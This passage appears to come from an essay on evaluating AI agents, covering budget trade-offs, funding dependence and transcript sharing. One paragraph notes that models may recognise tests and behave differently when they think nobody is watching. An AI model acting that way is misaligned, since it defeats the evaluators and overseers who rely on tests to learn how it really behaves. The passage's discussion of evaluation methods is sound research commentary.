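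An evaluator with a fixed budget also has to trade off measuring an agent's reliability against measuring its full ability. With $10,000, an evaluator can run 100 tasks ten times each if every attempt costs $10. If the agent needs $100 per attempt to show its full ability, the same budget covers only one attempt per task, which isn't enough to measure consistency.

Chen and colleagues warn that funding will increasingly determine which independent evaluators can take part. Even well-known critics already depend partly on the companies they assess. The Princeton reliability study, for example, used free computing credits from OpenAI and Google. The credits are not a sign of bias, but a company can withdraw them whenever it likes.

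Sharing transcripts would help a little. Wiedmann and colleagues released more than 18,000, which a student with no budget could search for mistakes, but trying a different prompt would still mean paying for new runs. Kalkar and colleagues discuss a fund that would separate the companies paying for evaluations from the organisations carrying them out. Chen and colleagues ask leaderboards to show the public the rising costs, and ask public bodies to build evaluation into any use of agents from the first day. They also want researchers from other disciplines to take part, which will be difficult if each study costs as much as a small grant.

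### Complaints that better methods leave standing

These methods address many of the complaints about measurement. Unpublished questions make it hard to tune an agent to the answers, repeated runs show how much results depend on luck, and user studies test whether agents with high scores help people. The methods are much less useful when a model recognises that it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, reasoning that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whatever it believed at the time. That is a good argument about ability, but it doesn't cover how the agent would behave if it thought nobody was watching.

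Good tests can also fail to change what companies do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) models a market of developers, funders and consumers in which competition and the flow of money produce failures even when every benchmark is well designed. A model is weaker evidence than data from a real market, but the result is plausible because companies tend to advertise their best scores.

Better tests would not settle whether agents deserve so much attention. Ethics researchers would learn far more from a field study of an agent that handles benefit claims than from a coding benchmark. But someone first has to decide that the study is worth a month of an evaluator's time, and an alignment researcher might prefer to spend that month studying a model's internals.
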